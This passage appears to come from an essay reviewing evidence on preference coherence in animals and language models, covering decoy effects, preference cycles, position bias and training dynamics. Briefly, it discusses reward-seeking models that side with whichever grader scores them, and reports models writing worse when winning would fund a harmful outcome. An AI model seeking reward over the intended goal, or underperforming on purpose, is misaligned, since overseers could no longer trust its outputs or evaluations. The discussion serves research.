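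Rough arithmetic shows how weak selection against incoherence could be. Suppose a bird meets a misleading set of options once in every 1,000 meals and loses 5% of the food in that meal. Overall, it loses 0.005% of its food. If its number of offspring falls in the same proportion, a bird that chooses consistently has an advantage of 0.00005. By a rule of thumb from population genetics, chance matters more than selection when an advantage is smaller than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective number of breeding animals. If that number is below about 10,000, the inconsistency might never disappear. If a brain that avoided the mistake raised the bird's food needs by 1%, the extra food would be 200 times the amount saved.

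Mistakes in decoy experiments also often do little harm, because the options start out nearly equal. For example, the capuchins that switched to the less-liked food got more pieces of it.

However, nobody knows how much incoherent choice reduces fitness. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* concludes that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence", but leaves it to future studies to test whether such biases occur in wild populations and how much they affect fitness. Without those measurements, we can't be sure that the jays' inconsistency is harmless. It may be a harmful side effect of a rule that is beneficial overall.

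### Do the same reasons apply to AI?

An AI system can have good reasons to let the available options change its choice. If someone asks an assistant to choose between two laptops and then adds a third that is light but slow, the assistant might reasonably infer that the person cares about weight. Its choice would violate IIA if we recorded only which laptop it picked. We can also tell an AI, but not a jay, that rejected options won't come back. If a capable model still behaves like the bird with the fly and the beetle, that is better evidence of a mistake than we could get from a jay. Nearly running out of time or money could also change an AI's choices in much the same way that hunger changes an animal's.

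Houston and colleagues' point about new environments applies almost unchanged to AI training. Several rules can earn the same reward in training but lead to different behavior afterwards, and training need not produce one that is consistent in every situation.

The limits of nerve cells are a weaker reason to expect incoherent AI. Artificial networks also rescale their internal signals, but digital arithmetic is far more precise than nerve cells, so 0.38 and 0.31 are as easy to tell apart as 0.50 and 0.40. Comparing many options also takes little computation. A system could score each of 100 options separately and rank them by score, and the ranking can't contain a cycle if the scores stay fixed. Even comparing every pair would take only 4,950 comparisons. But it is hard to score options well when their consequences are years away, and rough scores may depend on how the options are described.

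Animals and AI differ most in how much harm their inconsistent choices can do. A bird's inconsistency does little harm because nobody is looking for it. Companies run many copies of the same AI model, so anyone who finds a sequence of offers that makes one copy lose a dollar can repeat it with the others. Anyone with their own copy can also search for such a sequence automatically by trying millions of offers on it. A mistake that turns up by accident once in a million purchases would then quickly become expensive.

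Still, a company could remove the loss without removing the inconsistency. If it limited how many times its shopping agent may exchange the same item, the agent would keep its preference cycle, but the trader would make almost nothing from exploiting it.

AI might also be better than animals at correcting itself. A language model can read a list of its own choices, find a cycle and identify which choice it would change, which is the kind of self-reform Grace had in mind. But unless developers train the model on its corrections, its weights stay the same, and the next conversation usually starts with the old preferences. Unlike natural selection, developers could also reward consistent answers directly, for example by training the model to pick the same option when the options are reordered.

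### What training selects for

Most training rewards results, and whether that makes preferences more coherent depends on which habits happen to go along with good results. Reinforcement learning is the kind of training most like natural selection. A model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes in a model's traits during this process follow an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

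ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here T is the average level of a trait, s is how strongly one answer shows it, and ω is how many times as likely that answer is after an update as before. The second term covers changes in how strongly a given answer shows the trait, so it is zero for any trait we can measure from the answer alone.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers show some habit, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.15 and of the others by 0.9. The habit's share rises to 0.4 × 1.15 = 46%. This six-point rise equals the covariance between having the habit and the multiplier. A habit that tends to appear in rewarded answers spreads with them even if it didn't cause the reward, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

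They first tested the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each. The reward never depended on the trait, but the trait spread when it was correlated with good actions and declined when it was correlated with bad ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how often a wrong suggestion swayed the model. This match is limited evidence that the equation can predict such changes, because it is true by definition and uses probabilities measured after each update, but it is useful for showing where to look for their causes.

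To predict whether training would make a model's choices more coherent, we should look at whether inconsistent choices lower the reward. In many training tasks they can't. If a model chooses apples over pears in one task, pears over plums in another and plums over apples in a third, each choice gets its own reward, and the cycle affects none of them. An agent that makes all three choices during one long task, and pays for each swap, would do worse than one without the cycle. Training on long tasks with limited budgets should therefore push harder towards coherence than training on separate questions. The method Soubki and colleagues used for wrong suggestions could also track decoy effects, by measuring a model's choices with and without the decoy after each update.

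Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. If 1,000 updates are divided equally among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can benefit from all 1,000. With 100 environments, each local trick gets only 10 updates.

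Valuing everything on a single scale works in many environments, so training a model in many environments could favour coherence. But van der Weij and colleagues give a different example of a general strategy, which is seeking reward. A model that seeks reward may choose A over B for one grader and B over A for another. Its preferences about reward would be coherent, but anyone who tested its preferences between A and B would find them inconsistent.

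*Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it was very rare before training. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model sided more with the grader later in training, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

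Varied training may not produce one general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes three possible results of alternating between training objectives: a generalist, a model with a separate policy for each situation, or a model whose strategy keeps changing. The result depends partly on how easily the model can tell the training environments apart. If it can do so easily, it might learn to value the same thing differently in each, like the starlings that preferred whichever option had been the better one in the setting where they learned about it.

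### How much can animals tell us?

Animals are good evidence that a long and powerful process of optimization can leave incoherence in place. Natural selection can shape choice very precisely where precision improves fitness, as in starlings that closely track delays to food and ants that find good nests. Yet it left capuchins that change their choices because of food behind a panel. Anyone who expects training an AI for good results to produce coherence automatically has to explain why selection didn't produce it in capuchins.

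The reply is that capuchins never had to deal with a trader, couldn't inspect their own choices and had to fuel their brains with fruit. All three conditions could be different for AI. Selection also acts on whole animals through the number of offspring they leave, while a model can be rewarded for every answer, with an update calculated to make good answers more likely. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning rests on biologically implausible assumptions, and that reporting only average or best results hides the variety of behaviour that learning can produce. Both are reasons for caution when comparing a trained model with a species.

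The reply is strongest for choices where mistakes are damaging and somebody is trying to cause them. It gives much less reason to expect coherence where nobody tracks mistakes, and there the animal evidence seems to apply fairly well. An AI agent that trades shares all day should soon stop trading in cycles, but it could go on preferring one poem to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

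## Are more capable AI models more coherent?

More capable language models have fewer preference cycles, but other tests of coherence show no clear improvement. In these experiments, models choose between written options, and researchers measure capability by scores on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, or sometimes only by model size.

Comparing models avoids some of the problems of comparing species. A model doesn't get hungry, and if each question starts a new conversation, it can't tire of an option or learn during the experiment. Every model can take the same test. But a model's answer may depend on which option comes first or on small details of wording, and a model can state a preference for something it will never receive.

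### Cycles become rarer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked only about the most informative ones. They asked about each pair repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one over the other.

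They then looked for utilities that fit these probabilities. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next, with mean μ and variance σ², and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

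These utilities fit the choices of more capable models better. More capable models also had fewer cycles in their preferences. In the largest models, three outcomes picked at random formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random.

The models didn't receive what they chose, so these were stated preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked which of two questions to answer and then answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora, and models generally preferred explaining a concept to making an ethical judgment. In another, a model picked one of two work tasks from GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, and started on it.

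For the questions, more capable models again had lower cycle rates, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. The correlation ranged from −0.64 to −0.82 when Wang and colleagues replaced their measure of capability with six others. One of the six was the model's release date, so newer training methods might explain the trend just as well as capability does. Models from the same developer also share many traits, as related species do, so 20 models provide fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence.

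### Choosing by position

Some models tend to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of what it is. On the work tasks, this habit multiplied Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first option by about 257.

This habit of choosing by position creates cycles. Wang and colleagues showed each pair once, in random order, so a model that always picked the first option would in effect choose at random and form cycles in a quarter of triplets. If weaker models have stronger position habits, they will form more cycles even if their underlying preferences are as coherent as those of stronger models.

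To check this, the researchers left out the models whose position habit multiplied the odds by more than about three. For the Quora questions, this removed six models, and the correlation weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. For the work tasks, it removed seven and left a correlation of −0.25, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.42). But with only 13 models remaining, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.35, so this result doesn't rule out a trend.

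Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models included, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if we want to know whether someone could exploit the model, since a trader who controls the order of the options could take advantage of a position habit. But a position habit is a different flaw from a cycle in the model's preferences, and it is easier to deal with, because a developer can ask each question in both orders and ignore answers that disagree.

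An option's position can also affect models' choices in practical tasks. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents in more than 80,000 trials. Most were much more likely to choose a product if it had a higher rating. But position affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano so strongly that better ratings couldn't overcome it. Persuasive nudges also affected the agents' choices more than they affect people's.

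### Cycles or slips?

Even without a position habit, a model with a fixed ranking would produce some cycles if it occasionally picked the wrong option by mistake. By the formula used earlier for people, mistakes in 1% of choices would produce cycles in about 1% of triplets. So the decline in cycles could mean that larger models make fewer mistakes, not that their rankings are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models chose more decisively, which fits this explanation.

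Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided random slips by reading off the probability a model gave to each answer. They gave five models short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which of two was morally worse. Each of the six sets of descriptions covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and not harming people physically. Each model judged every set in two orders, making 60 tests.

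In 36 of the 60 tests (60%), the model's majority choices fit a single ranking. Seven items make 21 pairs, so a model that answered at random would produce such a ranking only about once in 400 tests. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight of the 36 tests, six of which were GPT-5.2's.

The choices fit the mixture model from earlier in only 13 of the 60 tests. In that model, a chooser's ranking may change but is always transitive. This result can't be fairly compared with those for students and gray jays, because those tests counted a violation only if it was too large to be due to chance. Here the probabilities involved no sampling, so even a tiny violation would count as a failure.

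Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the model's ranking or the violations it made in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Averaging can hide incoherence in models, just as it can in crows. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all its tests, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same moral ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual tests. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders of the options. This cancels out a simple habit of favoring one position, but it could also hide preferences that change with the order, so the low cycle rates they found may make large models look steadier than they are.

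### Making an option better

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the other. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variations of each, three worse than the original and three better. They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after checking that the order from worst to best was clear.

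The researchers compared each step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. As the steps on a ladder get better, a model should not become less likely to choose them over the same unrelated statement. They counted a model as consistent on a ladder and statement only if its choice rate never fell from one step to the next. On average, models were consistent in 59.5% of cases.

The table gives the percentage for the six models tested both with reasoning, where the model works through the question before answering, and without it.

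| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (full size) | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72% | 74% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning helped more than size. The smallest model with reasoning beat the full-size model without it, and Mini beat the full-size model with or without reasoning. But reasoning made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it, so reasoning may help only certain models. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

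Ajayi and colleagues describe the failures as intransitive preferences, but most of them could be fairly mild. Suppose a model chooses the fifth step over an unrelated statement 80% of the time, but the sixth step over that statement only 70% of the time. When the steps competed directly, models chose the better one in about 97% of trials, so moderate stochastic transitivity requires the model to choose the sixth step over the statement at least 80% of the time. The model fails this condition, as all 12 gray jays did. Its preferences would form a full cycle only if its choice rate fell from above 50% to below 50%, and the score doesn't distinguish cycles from smaller drops. The choice rates mostly rose as the steps improved.

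A model can also score well by always choosing the ladder step over the unrelated statement, because its choice rate then never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its choice rate clearly rose in only 58% of cases, the lowest figure of any model. These scores therefore don't reliably rank models by coherence, but they do show that a model with few cycles among one set of outcomes can still be inconsistent when we vary those outcomes slightly.

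### Adding a worse option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They asked 12 models to choose, without reasoning first, between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and risk level. The models' choices were mostly transitive. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86% to 100% of cases, compared with 50% for random choice.

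The models did much worse on IIA. The researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the original two, and measured how much this changed the odds between those two. If the odds changed by a factor of F, counting a fall to a third as a factor of 3, the score was

2 / (1 + F)

A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0.5 means the odds tripled or fell to a third. GPT-4o averaged 0.30, equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of almost 6, and Gemma 4 averaged 0.12, equivalent to a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.92.

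In the three pairs of models that differed mainly in size, the larger one always scored worse:

- Llama 3.1 scored 0.92 with 8 billion parameters and 0.76 with 70 billion.
- Qwen 3 scored 0.64 with 8 billion parameters and 0.32 with 14 billion.
- GPT-4o mini scored 0.59 and GPT-4o scored 0.30.

This may not show that coherence falls with capability, because the score favours models whose choices barely depend on the portfolios. A model that chose at random would score a perfect 1. Llama 3.1 8B came close to choosing at random. Improving a portfolio by one unit of utility, roughly one percentage point of return, multiplied its odds of choosing that portfolio by only 1.04, compared with 4.4 for Gemma 4. The larger Llama and Qwen models were also more responsive than the smaller ones, which may explain their lower scores. Responsiveness doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini,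 since GPT-4o was no more responsive.

Buchanan and Foster point out that the models' rankings stayed fairly stable, so the shifts would change which portfolio a model favours only when it is nearly indifferent between the options.

The third portfolio was also an unusual decoy because, like the one in Rath's experiments with rectangles, it was worse than both of the others. Researchers could instead add a portfolio that is clearly worse than only one of the others, test a family of models for violations of regularity, and see whether the effect is smaller in more capable models.

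### Gambles

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles at their expected utility. They added gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, to their list. If the fitted utilities were 2 for $100 and −1 for nothing, the gamble's utility should be 0.5.

The gap between the gambles' fitted utilities and their expected utilities shrank as models became more capable. This was also true when the researchers didn't state the probabilities. In one such case, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average utility of wins by individual candidates.

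This is one of the better pieces of evidence that capability brings models closer to expected utility. The fitted utilities depend on how reliably a model picks one option over another, and the fitting doesn't force a gamble's fitted utility to match its expected utility. But the test doesn't look for the specific reversals that Allais found in people and that Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues looked for in monkeys. A model could have a small average error and still reverse its preferences in those cases.

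### Do models act on their preferences?

According to the coherence argument, an advanced agent will act to bring about the outcomes it prefers, as well as rank them consistently in a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. But these questions still test what a model says it would choose rather than how it acts.

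Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Then they gave each model a writing task, such as an essay or a grant proposal, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked either high or low. Other models judged which piece of writing was better, without knowing the prize.

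| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Strong request for effort or no such request | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 41% |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly. The result of 51% was indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. A strong request for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they could have written better. They also took the prize into account, because they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

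The result could have explanations other than the preferences being empty. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, or they may have been trying to do good work whatever the prize, as a professional might for any client. The harmful outcomes may also have triggered a habit of refusing harmful requests, which needn't involve weighing outcomes. But the result does weaken the inference that a model with consistent answers pursues what it ranks highest.

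Models may act on their preferences more when the choice is about their own work. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models did the tasks they picked, and the more capable models avoided long, tedious tasks more strongly. This shows that a preference can determine what a model does next, but not that the model would plan or make sacrifices to get what it prefers.

### When the errors vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question: when a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? One of the researchers was Sohl-Dickstein, who ran the 2023 survey of intelligence and coherence. The researchers gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the average error into two parts:

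Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers then calculated the share of the error that comes from variance, which they call "error-incoherence":

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and each of these invented models answers it many times. Models with two answers give each one half the time.

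| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 11 or 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 8 or 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The model that always answers 14 is the least accurate but has no error-incoherence, because it makes the same mistake every time. The model that answers 8 or 12 is the most accurate, but all its error comes from variance. The researchers compare errors from bias to an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and errors from variance to an industrial accident.

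Their clearest finding was that Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all had higher error-incoherence on questions that took more reasoning. These questions were also harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the others. The same was true of programming tasks when a model took more actions than usual.

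Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but the same or slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

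These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning made GPT-5.4 more consistent, because letting a model reason more is different from observing that it happened to reason for longer. When Hägele and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning a model could do, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt, though, may be a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

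### Does this measure coherent preferences?

Error-incoherence can rise even as a model's answers become more accurate and vary less. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, the total error drops from 13 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 31% (4/13) to 67% (2/3). A higher figure therefore doesn't mean that a model behaves more erratically overall.

We also can't learn much about a model's preferences from its error-incoherence. Suppose a model always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and we wanted it to choose A over C. It makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is zero, although its preferences form a cycle that a trader could exploit. A model that has a fixed ranking but makes random mistakes would have high error-incoherence and no cycle in its preferences. Good strategy can even require variance, since a player who always chooses rock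 will soon lose at rock-paper-scissors. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", and the researchers later renamed it to make clear that it describes only errors.

There is also a technical problem with the results on model size. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) examined the formula that the researchers used for multiple-choice questions. When each attempt gives a single answer, the formula comes close to

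Error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − q)

where m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and q is the share that give the right one. If the most common answer is right, m equals q and the result is 100%, however rarely the model goes wrong.

| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
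| 97% | 2% | 1% | 100% |

If a model improved from 30% right to 97% right on a question, its error-incoherence would rise from 57% to 100%, even though its answers had become much more consistent. This could make error-incoherence rise with model size on hard questions, where small models often settle on a wrong answer and larger ones start to get it right. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* found that error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. On four other measures of how much a model's answers vary, the largest model in every family varied less than the smallest.

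The finding about longer reasoning holds up better, because it comes from comparing attempts with similar accuracy. If the share of right answers stays the same, error-incoherence can rise only if the wrong answers become more scattered. To test whether preferences also become less stable, researchers could offer a model the same pairs of options many times, sort its choices by how long it reasoned, and check whether the choices made after the longest reasoning contain more cycles.
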